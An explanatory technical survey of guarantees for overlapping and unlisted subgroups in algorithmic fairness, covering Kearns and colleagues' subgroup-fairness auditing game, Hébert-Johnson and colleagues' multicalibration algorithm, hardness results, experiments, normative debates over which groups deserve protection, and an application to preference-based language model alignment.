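# Guarantees for overlapping groups that nobody listed in advance: methods, costs and use in AI alignment

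## How an average can hide failures in overlapping groups

Multi-group guarantees are mathematical promises about how a model behaves on every group in a large family, including groups that overlap and groups that nobody listed in advance. Computer scientists began to develop them around 2017 in research on algorithmic fairness. They worried that a model could work well for the whole population, and for each age band or ethnic group on its own, but still fail people who belong to two or three such categories at once. The early work dealt with predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. More recent work applies the idea to language models, whose developers train them on the preferences of many users.

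A small invented example shows how the failure comes about. A hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It knows two things about each patient: young or old, and rural or urban. The four combinations are equally common, and patients return at these rates:

| | Rural | Urban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Old | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

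Suppose the hospital's model gives every patient a score of 0.4. Half of the young patients are rural and half are urban, so 40% of young patients return. The same calculation gives 40% for old, rural and urban patients. The score is right on average for all four broad groups, but it is wrong by 0.2 in every cell of the table. It is too high for young rural and old urban patients and too low for young urban and old rural patients.

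The usual checks miss this. A model has good *calibration* when its scores match how often the outcome happens, so that about 30% of cases with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. The constant score of 0.4 passes, because 40% of the people who receive it do return. A model that predicts the overall average for everyone always passes, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out. *Squared error*, the average of (score − outcome)² where the outcome is 1 or 0, differs only slightly, from 0.24 for the constant score to 0.20 for a model that predicts all four groups' true rates. A hospital that does not know those rates cannot tell that 0.20 is achievable. The best-fitting regression on age and place would also give everyone 0.4, unless it included a term for the combination.

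*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of this pattern. Its hypothetical classifier accepts only black men and white women. If race and gender are independent and evenly split, the classifier accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women.

The pattern also appears in real data, though usually less neatly. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, studied 160,016 visits to a Boston emergency department. Before correction, the mean calibration error across combinations of ethnicity and gender was 0.083. Correcting for ethnicity and gender separately reduced it to 0.074, and correcting for the combinations reduced it to 0.065, while the model ranked patients by risk as well as before. Correcting for single attributes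 therefore achieved half the improvement of correcting for combinations. At a children's hospital in the same study, it achieved about four fifths (0.111 to 0.086, against 0.080 for the combinations). In the invented table it would achieve none, so that table is an extreme case.

Larger gaps appear when the groups go beyond demographics. *CIFA* (Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that guess gender from photographs of faces, using groups that combined race and age with conditions such as lighting and image quality. One classifier was right on 92.34% of the UTKFace test set. Its accuracy was 86.59% on brightly lit photographs, its worst single visual condition, and 65.91% on the worst combination. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because 65.91% is the lowest of many noisy estimates, and a group of only 44 images, 29 of them classified correctly, would produce that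 figure. But on a second dataset, FairFace, two different classifiers both showed gaps of more than 21 percentage points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

### Why listing the groups does not work

Listing the combinations and estimating a rate for each is the right approach with four cells, but the list grows quickly as attributes are added. Given *a* yes/no attributes, a group can require each attribute to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which makes 3^a groups, counting the whole population as one. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) uses this count. Two attributes give 9 groups, ten give 59,049 and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Attributes with more than two values produce even more groups. For *a* attributes with K values each, the general formula in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives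 (K + 1)^a − 1 groups, leaving out the whole population. Ten attributes with five values each make more than 60 million.

A model that is right in each of the 2^a finest cells, the ones that fix every attribute, is right in every larger group built from them. But estimating each cell separately splits the data. With 10,000 patients and ten attributes, there are 1,024 cells with about ten patients in each, if they spread evenly. A return rate estimated from ten patients has a standard error of about 0.15, nearly as large as the error of 0.2 that the separate estimates were supposed to remove. With twenty attributes, at least 99% of the cells are empty.

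Broad groups have plenty of data, so the hospital could instead fit one model for young patients, one for urban patients, and so on, but these groups overlap. Each patient belongs to 2^a of the 3^a groups, since every attribute can either take that patient's value or be left out of the group's description. With ten attributes, each patient belongs to 1,024 groups but gets only one score. If the model for young people returns 0.3 and the model for urban people returns 0.5, neither model determines what score a young urban patient should receive. Adjusting the scores one group at a time does not solve this, because a correction for young patients also changes the scores of young urban patients and can make the urban average wrong. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) notes that recalibrating hospital risk scores separately for each group fails once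 the groups overlap or become too many to list.

We also can't demand that a classifier work well for every conceivable set of people. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, as Kearns and colleagues observe, and a rule against that would forbid all mistakes. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from weather forecasting. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was badly off on the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked those days out in advance, so it seems wrong to blame the forecaster.

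### Groups as rules

The solution is to define groups by rules and limit which rules are allowed. A *group* is the set of people or inputs that a rule selects based on their observed features, such as "young and rural". A *group class* is the set of all rules that a guarantee covers, such as all conjunctions of up to four attributes, or all small decision trees. A group is *efficiently identifiable* if a rule in the class can compute who belongs to it from the observed features. Young rural patients are such a group, but the patients who will in fact return are not, unless the features reveal who they are. *Group mass* is the share of the population in the group, which is 0.25 for young rural patients.

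The choice of class matters a good deal. "Young rural or old urban" is a group with half the population in it, and the constant score is too high for that half by 0.2. A class of single-attribute rules does not contain this group, and neither does a class of conjunctions, though the conjunctions do contain its two halves. A decision tree that asks first about age and then about place picks it out directly. The rules also need not mention any protected trait. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry about a lender that gives every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. Those scores are calibrated within the community, and they still shut out its creditworthy members. If some rule in the class can find the creditworthy members, a guarantee for the class covers them as well. (The guarantee they propose is multicalibration, which requires calibrated scores on every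 group in the class at once.)

Checking this many groups has a surprisingly low *sample complexity*, which is the number of examples needed to reach a given error. Suppose we want to estimate the share of the population that both belongs to a given group and has the outcome. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), about 18,400 random patients are enough to estimate this share for one group to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. About 128,000 are enough to do so for all 3.5 billion groups that twenty attributes define. The data requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, and therefore linearly with the number of attributes. Checking the groups one by one, however, takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

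Some classes are infinite, so the logarithm of their size gives no useful bound. For example, "older than t" is a different rule for every value of t. Learning theorists instead use the *VC dimension* (d), the largest number of cases that the rules can split into yes and no in every possible way. An age threshold can put one patient on either side, but it can never accept the younger of two patients and reject the older. The VC dimension of these rules is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many of them. Kearns and colleagues show that about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, suffice to estimate to within ε how badly a given classifier violates their fairness conditions. Here d is the sum of the VC dimensions of the class of groups and the class of classifiers under consideration.

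Theorists usually assume that an auditor, a procedure that looks for groups on which a model is wrong, can call an *ERM oracle*. This lets it search a huge class of groups without listing them. ERM stands for empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the rule that best fits the data. The oracle takes a list of cases, each with a positive or negative weight, and returns the rule in the class that selects the cases with the largest total weight. If the cases are the hospital's patients, each weighted by outcome minus score, the oracle looks for the group whose scores are too low by the largest total. With small decision trees as the class and enough patients, it returns "young urban or old rural". With single-attribute rules it finds nothing beyond noise, because the weights cancel within the young, old, rural and urban groups. The oracle is an idealization. In practice, an auditor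 uses an ordinary learning algorithm instead, which is not guaranteed to find the best rule.

### Small groups get weaker guarantees

Many guarantees measure a violation over the whole population. If g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, p(X) is the score and Y the outcome, a typical condition is

|E[g(X)(p(X) − Y)]| ≤ ε.

People outside the group contribute zero to this average, so a small group can only move it a little. The average error among members is this average divided by the group's mass, so a violation of ε over the population can be an error of ε/mass inside the group.

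With ε = 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can have an average error of at most 0.02. For a 5% group the limit is 0.2, as large as the error in the hospital example. For a 1% group it is 1, which is no limit for scores between 0 and 1. Each cell in the hospital example holds 25% of the population, so an error of 0.2 in a cell counts as only 0.05 when weighted by the cell's size. The constant score of 0.4 would therefore satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.05.

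Kearns and colleagues deliberately discount violations in small groups by multiplying the size of each violation by the group's share of the population, because a sample can't reliably show what happens in a group it barely contains. Estimating a rate to within 0.05 takes roughly 400 members of the group, which means a sample of about 8,000 people for a 5% group and about 400,000 for a 0.1% group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead assume that every group exceeds some minimum size, and Lett and colleagues left out groups below 0.1% of visits. Their smallest remaining group, American Indian or Alaska Native men, had a calibration error of 0.097 after the full correction, with a 95% interval from 0.033 to 0.159, which is too wide to tell whether the model serves these men well.

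Dividing by the mass gives a worst-case bound, though, and some methods give each group its own, tighter bound. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound whose main term shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled users in the group. For a 5% group, that term is about 4.5 times as large as for the whole population, whereas dividing by the mass would make it 20 times as large.

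### From outcomes to preferences

Brodkey and colleagues are concerned with language models, where the data look different. Developers show a person two answers to the same question and record which one the person chooses. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), somebody asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person picks the Ramaphosa answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

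Suppose the four numbers in the hospital table are instead the share of users in each cell who prefer a long answer to a short one. A reward model that has no information about which cell a user is in learns the average, 0.4, and training pushes the language model towards short answers for everyone, even though half of the users are in cells where 60% prefer the long one. Learning a separate policy for each combination of groups runs into the same difficulty as before. Brodkey and colleagues count up to 2^K learning problems for K overlapping groups, each with a fraction of the data.

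There is some evidence that language models have served users worse when they belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. Accuracy fell most when the user was both less educated and a non-native speaker of English. Those models are long out of date, and the researchers acknowledge that using language models to write most of the biographies may have exaggerated the effect. The result is therefore better evidence that such failures can happen than that they are common now.

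A hospital readmission score can be checked against whether the patient comes back, but a person's choice between two answers does not show how much they cared, or why. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But some people meant sourced claims by truthfulness, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included.

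We need to know what each multi-group method guarantees, to which groups, and how much data and computation it needs. We also need to know whether such guarantees help align a language model with its users. That depends partly on whether people who want different things from a model also differ in some feature that a simple rule can detect.

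## Auditing a classifier for unfairness to subgroups

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* is about classifiers, which give yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. Kearns and colleagues wanted to check whether a classifier treats some group much worse than everyone else, and to train classifiers that don't. They separated protected attributes, such as race and gender, from other features. The classifier may use all the features, but the rules that define groups may use only the protected attributes.

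### Two definitions of subgroup fairness

The first definition compares acceptance rates, a standard known as statistical parity. Let SP(D) be the share of people whom classifier D accepts, and SP(D, g) the share it accepts within group g. The classifier is γ-fair if every group in the class satisfies

Pr[g(x) = 1] × |SP(D) − SP(D, g)| ≤ γ.

The first factor is the group mass. For the classifier from the previous section that accepts only black men and white women, the violation for black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Under this definition, no group's violation can exceed 0.25, so a γ that looks small can still permit a large gap.

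The second definition compares false-positive rates. FP(D) is the share of true negatives, people whose real outcome is negative (y = 0), whom the classifier labels positive. The condition becomes

Pr[g(x) = 1, y = 0] × |FP(D) − FP(D, g)| ≤ γ.

The weight is now the share of the population that belongs to the group and has a negative outcome. A perfect classifier makes no false positives, so it always passes, but it can fail statistical parity because groups may differ in their true outcomes.

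Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that weighting violations by a group's share of the data lowers the standard of fairness for small groups and leaves the smallest unprotected. They note that disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data. They also argue that the weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but 15% of the time for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its violation is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the violation rises to 0.14, though the model treats the group no worse. An auditor could avoid this by weighting by the group's share of the real population, but that would not help a group that really is small.

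### The game between a learner and an auditor

To train a fair classifier, an algorithm has to minimise error while keeping the violation below γ for every group, and there may be billions of groups. Kearns and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game between two procedures inside the training algorithm, a learner and an auditor, in which one's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks classifiers to minimise error plus a penalty for unfairness. The auditor chooses which group the penalty applies to and can give it a weight of up to C.

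In the version that the researchers ran, each round has two steps:

1. The learner picks the classifier that would do best against the average of the auditor's past choices.
2. The auditor takes an equal mixture of all the learner's classifiers so far and finds the group with the largest violation. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor puts the full weight C on that group. Otherwise it charges no penalty.

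Each step takes one or two calls to an ERM oracle. The penalty changes how much each false positive adds to the learner's loss. Suppose a group has too many false positives, contains 30% of all true negatives and carries a weight of 10. An ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss. A false positive inside the group adds 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 8. A false positive outside it adds 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2, which lowers the total loss, because it raises the overall false positive rate and so narrows the gap between that rate and the group's.

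The researchers also give a version that provably converges in a polynomial number of rounds. Its learner adds random noise to the losses before choosing a classifier, a method called Follow the Perturbed Leader. Over many rounds, this keeps the learner's average loss close to that of the best single classifier in hindsight. The auditor always picks the worst-treated group. Together, these strategies bring the players' average choices close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing strategy. No large violation can remain at that point, because the auditor would impose a penalty of C times its size, and the learner would do better to give everyone the same label, which is fair to every group and has an error of at most 1. The final violation therefore exceeds γ by little more than 1/C.

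This version is slow. For 1,994 cases, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 6.6 million rounds, each with many oracle calls. The two-step version, called fictitious play, needs much less computation per round but is only known to converge in the limit. The researchers set C to 10, for which the bound allows violations about 0.1 above γ. The largest violation they found without any fairness constraint was only about 0.025, so the theory guaranteed no improvement on their data. The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

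The algorithm outputs a random mixture of the learner's classifiers, drawing one to apply to each person. Mixing helps because two classifiers that are unfair in opposite directions can be fair on average. It also ensures that an equilibrium exists. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to some reply, but choosing at random does not lose on average. Similarly, if the learner has to commit to one classifier, every choice may lose to some reply. The drawback of mixing is that two people with identical features can get different decisions. The guarantee equalises their groups' chances before the draw.

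### Why auditing is as hard as learning from noisy labels

The auditor's step is the hard one. Kearns and colleagues prove it is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. "Agnostic" means that there may be no rule that fits the labels well. If some rule in the class has error at most 1/2 − ε, the learner must find a rule with error at most 1/2 − ε′, where ε′ may be smaller than ε.

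The link is easiest to see when the classifier accepts half of the population. Treat its decisions as labels, and use membership of a group to predict them. If the group's acceptance rate is above average, predict "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. If the rate is below average, do the opposite. The prediction is then right with probability

1/2 + 2 × (group mass × gap in acceptance rates).

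The term in brackets is the group's violation. In the example, the prediction that the classifier rejects black women and accepts everyone else is correct 75% of the time, which is 1/2 + 2 × 0.125. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) proves a general form of this identity. Kearns and colleagues use slightly looser inequalities.

The reduction works in both directions:

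- **From learning to auditing.** If a classifier is unfair to some group, membership of that group predicts its decisions better than chance. A weak agnostic learner can therefore find a rule that does so, and that rule or its opposite picks out a group with a violation.
- **From auditing to learning.** Given a learning problem with noisy labels, pretend that the labels are a classifier's decisions and run the auditor on them. Any unfairly treated group that it finds gives a rule that beats chance.

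For false positives, the same argument applies to the true negatives alone.

Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve weak agnostic learning in every case, even for conjunctions or linear threshold rules. (A linear threshold rule checks whether a weighted sum of the features exceeds a cutoff.) If so, the second reduction implies that no efficient algorithm can audit every classifier for these groups. Every efficient auditor would fail on some populations and classifiers, but this worst-case result does not show how common those failures are. The equivalence between learning and auditing also holds for each dataset separately, so a heuristic that learns well on a particular dataset can audit well on it too.

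When a heuristic auditor reports an unfairly treated group, anyone can check that group's rates on new data, but when it reports nothing, either the classifier may be fair or the search may have failed. Hsu and colleagues point out that commonly used regression methods carry no guarantee even in principle, and that commercial optimisation software can't always be trusted when it reports that no unfairly treated group exists.

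Some guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions about the data. If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and every group is defined by a linear threshold rule that selects exactly half the population, Hsu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the worst-treated group to within any fixed error in polynomial time. The running time rises steeply as that error shrinks. If the cutoff can vary, so that groups differ in size, they show that no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee anything useful, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

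*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends the hardness result to the half-population groups. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time auditor can guarantee an error that shrinks slightly faster than 1/√(log d), where d is the number of features. In the paper's construction, decisions alternate between yes and no in thin stripes along a secret direction. A group defined by that direction has a slightly unequal acceptance rate, but the decisions look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't know the direction. The result rules out a fast, high-precision fairness audit that works for every classifier, although a real classifier is unlikely to produce such stripes by accident.

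### What the experiments found

Kearns and colleagues first tested fictitious play on Communities and Crime, a dataset about 1,994 US communities. The classifier predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. It used 122 features, and the auditor used 18 protected ones, mostly about race, such as the share of residents in each racial group and average income by race. The most accurate classifier had an error of about 0.12 and a false-positive violation of 0.025. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could detect raised the error to about 0.21. Labelling every community low-crime gives an error of 0.30, so removing this unfairness eliminated about half of the classifier's advantage over that baseline.

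Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, followed up with four datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Prediction | Protected attributes | Error of always guessing the commonest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18, about race | 0.30 |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4: race, income, age, gender | 0.49 |
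| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5, covering age, gender, relationships and alcohol use | 0.47 |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 3: age, race, gender | 0.50 |

Partial fairness increased error much less than perfect fairness did. On Communities and Crime, the violation fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a group whose true negatives make up 10% of the data, this reduction would mean cutting a 26-point gap in false-positive rates to less than 5 points. On the Student data, the measured violation fell to zero while the error rose by about 2 percentage points.

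The follow-up also tested whether equalising false-positive rates for each protected attribute separately is enough to make a classifier fair to subgroups. On the Law School dataset, this gave almost the same subgroup fairness as the learner-auditor game, but on the other three datasets it left considerably more subgroup unfairness. One of those three, Adult, has even fewer protected attributes than Law School, so having few attributes does not guarantee that the simpler method is enough.

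On Adult, the algorithm had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, though it produced some useful trade-offs. The measured violations are also lower bounds, because the auditor was a regression heuristic that could have missed worse-treated groups. To check, the researchers reran Communities and Crime with only two protected attributes, the percentages of white and black residents, and measured 400 groups directly. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 after about 1,300 rounds, so the heuristic had not missed any large unfairness in this small case. The initial classifier wrongly flagged majority-white communities more often. This bias had reversed by round 7 and swung back by round 13, before the mixture gradually evened out.

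A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured every result on the training data. The two classes of rules have a combined VC dimension of about 140. With 1,994 communities, the previous section's bound of d/ε² examples therefore guarantees only that the measured violation is within about 0.27 of the violation on new data, ignoring logarithmic factors. This margin is about ten times the unfairness the algorithm was removing. Kearns and colleagues expected real performance to be much better than the worst case, but they left tests on new data to later work.

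### Which groups deserve protection

A linear threshold rule over 18 racial statistics can pick out a set of communities that nobody would recognise as a group, and it is not obvious that such a set has any claim to equal treatment. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) describes how anti-discrimination law usually protects only socially salient groups, meaning groups whose perceived membership shapes social life in many settings. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau holds that mistreating a random set of people may be wrong, but is not wrongful discrimination in the legal sense. Benjamin Eidelson disagrees, holding that hiring by eye colour would be discrimination even in a society that attaches no importance to eye colour.

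*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a causal test, limiting group fairness to socially salient groups whose membership plausibly helps cause the inequality. It also compares people only when they have equal moral claims to the decision. A person could apply such a test to one group that an auditor has found, but not to billions of groups in advance.

A court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which Hsu and colleagues discuss. Five Black women sued over a seniority system that harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, partly because the judge feared that protected classes would multiply. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) raises the same worry about Kearns and colleagues' method, since it is unclear when to stop dividing people into smaller intersections,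 and each one needs a large sample. But it also finds too little moral justification for considering only one attribute at a time.

One reply is to restrict the class to rules over protected attributes, as Kearns and colleagues do. Society has already decided that these traits matter, and the method extends the protection to their combinations. They cite Facebook's hate-speech policy, which in 2017 covered combinations of protected traits and so treated black women as a protected class. This reply works well for conjunctions such as "black women", but less well for weighted sums of 18 statistics, which may mean nothing to anyone even though they use only protected attributes. An audit restricted in this way would also miss the creditworthy people in a poor community, described in the previous section, if only their financial records set them apart.

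The auditor also can't tell from the violation alone whether a disadvantage is intersectional in the sense that mattered in *DeGraffenreid*. Suppose black women have an acceptance rate of 0.3 and the overall rate is 0.5. Race and gender might each lower the rate by a fixed amount, so that black men and white women are at 0.5 and white men at 0.7. Or black men and white women might be at 0.7 and white men at 0.3, so that neither race nor gender matters on its own. The violation for black women is 0.05 in both cases. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, found that current metrics respond more to disadvantages that add up than to those that arise only from a combination. A lawyer who needed to show harm to black women in particular would have to compare all four rates.

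Equal rates can also be the wrong goal, even for groups that clearly deserve protection. If groups differ in their true outcomes, statistical parity requires some wrong decisions, and Himmelreich and colleagues object that a model can improve its parity score by making predictions that its developer knows to be false. Equal false-positive rates avoid that problem but can still do harm. In lending, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay, a group with unusually few bad loans may end up with more of them, because the constraint limits gaps in both directions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) shows that statistical fairness criteria differ fundamentally from what people would choose if they did not know which group they would belong to.

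Kearns and colleagues answer that the algorithm produces a range of trade-offs, and that policymakers and the people affected should choose among them. That settles how much accuracy to give up for equality, but it does not help if equality is the wrong goal. Himmelreich and colleagues propose requiring instead that a model work well enough for every group. In the stricter of their two versions, a model meets a given level only if the lower end of each group's confidence interval reaches it. With a measured accuracy of 0.80, a group of 1,000 people supports a level of 0.78, while a group of 25 supports only 0.67. The same standard applies to small groups, developers have a reason to collect more data about them, and making the model worse for one group never helps it pass. With thousands of groups, however, a few will score badly by chance, and the proposal does not yet fully correct for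 that.

The objection about moral standing is strongest against forcing equal rates on every group a computer can describe. It is weaker against searching those groups for gaps, because a person can decide whether any gap the auditor finds is unjust.

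## Calibrating predictions for every group a simple rule can pick out

Kearns and colleagues required equal rates across groups, which can conflict with the groups' true outcomes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, required scores to match the members' outcomes in every group in the class. The true probabilities always meet this requirement, so the method loses little accuracy, but for the same reason it can't correct for bad data.

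### Two requirements

Write p(x) for the score that a model gives person x, and p\*(x) for that person's true probability of the outcome, given the features available. The weaker requirement is *multiaccuracy*. A model is multiaccurate with tolerance α if, for every group S in the class,

|E[p(x) − p\*(x) | x in S]| ≤ α.

In other words, the average score in each group is about right. Nobody observes p\*, but in a large enough group the average outcome is close to the average of p\*.

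Multiaccuracy allows arbitrary distinctions within a group. Suppose every member of a group has a true chance of 0.5, and the model gives a random half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The group's average score is right, but every score is off by 0.5. The scores also average about 0.5 in any large subgroup that a simple rule can pick out, so adding more such groups to the class does not help.

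*Multicalibration* catches this by checking each score separately. Take the members of S who receive the score v, and call them a slice of the group. The 2018 definition says that for every group in the class, after leaving out at most a fraction α of its members, every remaining slice must satisfy

|v − E[p\*(x) | x in S and p(x) = v]| ≤ α.

The slice with a score of 1 now fails, because only half of its members have the outcome. The definition leaves out a fraction α because some slices are too small to check.

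Later papers usually combine the slices into one number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines the error as

max over groups g of Σ over scores v of |E[g(X) · 1{p(X) = v} · (v − Y)]|,

where g(X) is 1 for members of the group, 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for people with the score v, and Y is the outcome. For each group, this adds up the absolute bias at every score, weighted by the slice's share of the population, and then it takes the worst group. The hospital's constant score of 0.4 has only one slice per group. If the class consists of conjunctions, the worst group is a single cell, and the error is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the class consists of small decision trees, the worst group is "young urban or old rural" or its complement, and the error is 0.1. A stricter "swap" version, which Okoroafor also studies, picks the worst group separately at each score.

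Summing the errors over all slices closes a loophole. Suppose a definition instead limited the population-weighted error in each slice to 0.01, and a model gave each patient a random score from 100 evenly spaced values. Each slice would hold about 1% of the patients, so none could exceed the limit, however useless the scores were. If 40% of patients return, the bias summed over all slices is about 0.26. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues close the same loophole by measuring the error in each slice relative to the slice's size.

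### Finding and correcting errors

The algorithm for multicalibration repeats one simple operation:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start from the scores of an existing model.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width λ. Search for a group and a bin where the members' average outcome differs from their average score by more than the tolerance. Ignore slices with less than a fraction αλ of the group.
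3. Shift every score in that slice by the difference, and cut off any score that falls below 0 or rises above 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no slice fails. Then give everyone in a bin that bin's average score.

There are 1/λ bins, so the ignored slices together contain at most a fraction α of any group, which is the share that the definition leaves out.

Take the hospital again, with a class that contains the whole population, the single attributes and their combinations. From a starting score of 0.5, one correction for the whole population brings everyone to 0.4, the constant score from the first section. Four more corrections can then finish the job:

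| Failing slice | Who is in it | Return rate | New score | Squared error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and rural, score 0.4 | Young rural | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Young, score 0.4 | Young urban | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Rural, score 0.4 | Old rural | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Everyone with score 0.4 | Old urban | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Changing the prediction for a slice to the slice's average outcome lowers the squared error by the slice's share of the population times the square of the change. Each correction here lowers the error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01, and together they remove all 0.04 of the avoidable error.

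Only the first of these four corrections needs an intersection of groups. While everyone has a score of 0.4, the errors for young rural and young urban patients cancel, so young patients as a whole show no error. Once the young rural patients have moved to 0.2, the only young patients left at 0.4 are urban, and a rule about age alone is enough to detect their error. The predictions would now fail even an ordinary calibration check on the whole population, because the patients still at 0.4 return at a rate of about 0.47. If the algorithm had corrected all of those patients together next, it would have needed five corrections instead of four, with the same total gain.

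If the class had contained only single-attribute rules, however, the algorithm would have stopped at 0.4 for everyone. The constant score and the true rates are both multicalibrated for that class, so the guarantee does not determine which of them the hospital gets.

Real data bring two complications. Each correction changes which people share a score, so the algorithm has to keep rounding scores into bins. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) identifies this difficulty in all methods of this type. The slices also depend on earlier corrections based on the same patients, which can lead to overfitting. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore put a procedure between the algorithm and the data. The algorithm submits its current average score for a slice. If that score is close enough to the true average, the procedure only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns an estimate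 of the true average. It also adds noise so that no single patient's record has much influence on the answers. Most checks therefore reveal very little about the sample.

### Why the corrections end

Every correction reduces the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities. If each group makes up at least a share γ of the population, any slice that the algorithm corrects contains at least αλγ of the population, and its average is wrong by at least α/2. After allowing for estimation errors, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that each correction reduces the distance by at least α³λγ/16. If every score starts at 0.5, the distance starts at no more than 1/4, and it can't fall below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 4/(α³λγ) corrections. With α and λ at 0.1 and every group at least 5% of the population, the limit is 800,000 corrections. This limit assumes the smallest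 possible reduction at every step.

The same argument shows why accuracy does not suffer. If the algorithm starts from an existing model h, no correction moves the scores further from the truth on average, and only the final rounding can cost a little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove something stronger for any multicalibrated predictor x whose class includes the sets of people to whom h gives similar scores:

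(squared distance of h from p\*) − (squared distance of x from p\*) ≥ E[(x − h)²] − (4α + λ).

So if multicalibration changes a model's scores a lot, the change must be an improvement. In the hospital example, every score moves by 0.2, so E[(x − h)²] is 0.04, and the squared distance falls by the same amount. But with α and λ both at 0.01, the last term in the theorem is 0.05, which is larger than 0.04, so the theorem would not have guaranteed any gain for the hospital.

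Multicalibration avoids the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that Kearns and colleagues measured, because the true probabilities always satisfy it. But the model must be flexible enough to include the corrections, which may be impossible if the developer insists on a short scoring formula.

The corrected model is the starting model followed by a list of instructions such as "if the patient is young and the current score is 0.4, add 0.2". If testing membership of a group takes a circuit of size s, and λ is about as large as α, the whole model's size is roughly s/(α⁴γ). This size does not depend on the number of groups or the complexity of the true probabilities. Even if a class contains billions of groups, the model includes only those that the algorithm corrected.

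The number of groups does affect the search. As with auditing, the search can be treated as a learning problem instead of checking groups one at a time. Within one bin, each person's label is the score minus the outcome. If some group's scores are too high, a weak agnostic learner can find a rule correlated with these labels. That rule need not belong to the class, because shifting scores in proportion to any rule correlated with the errors reduces the squared distance.

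The reverse also holds, as it did for auditing. Fitting a multicalibrated predictor to noisy labels and rounding its scores to yes or no gives a weak agnostic learner, so multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm that handles every class must have a running time that grows as some power of the number of groups.

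### When every person is a group

A larger class of groups gives a stronger guarantee, and at the extreme it forces the scores close to the true probabilities. If each person counts as a group of one, every score must be within α of that person's true probability. If the class contains every possible set of people, even multiaccuracy is enough to keep the scores close on average. The class then includes the group of everyone whose score is too high and the group of everyone else. If the population-weighted error of each of these groups is at most ε, the average absolute error over all individuals is at most 2ε.

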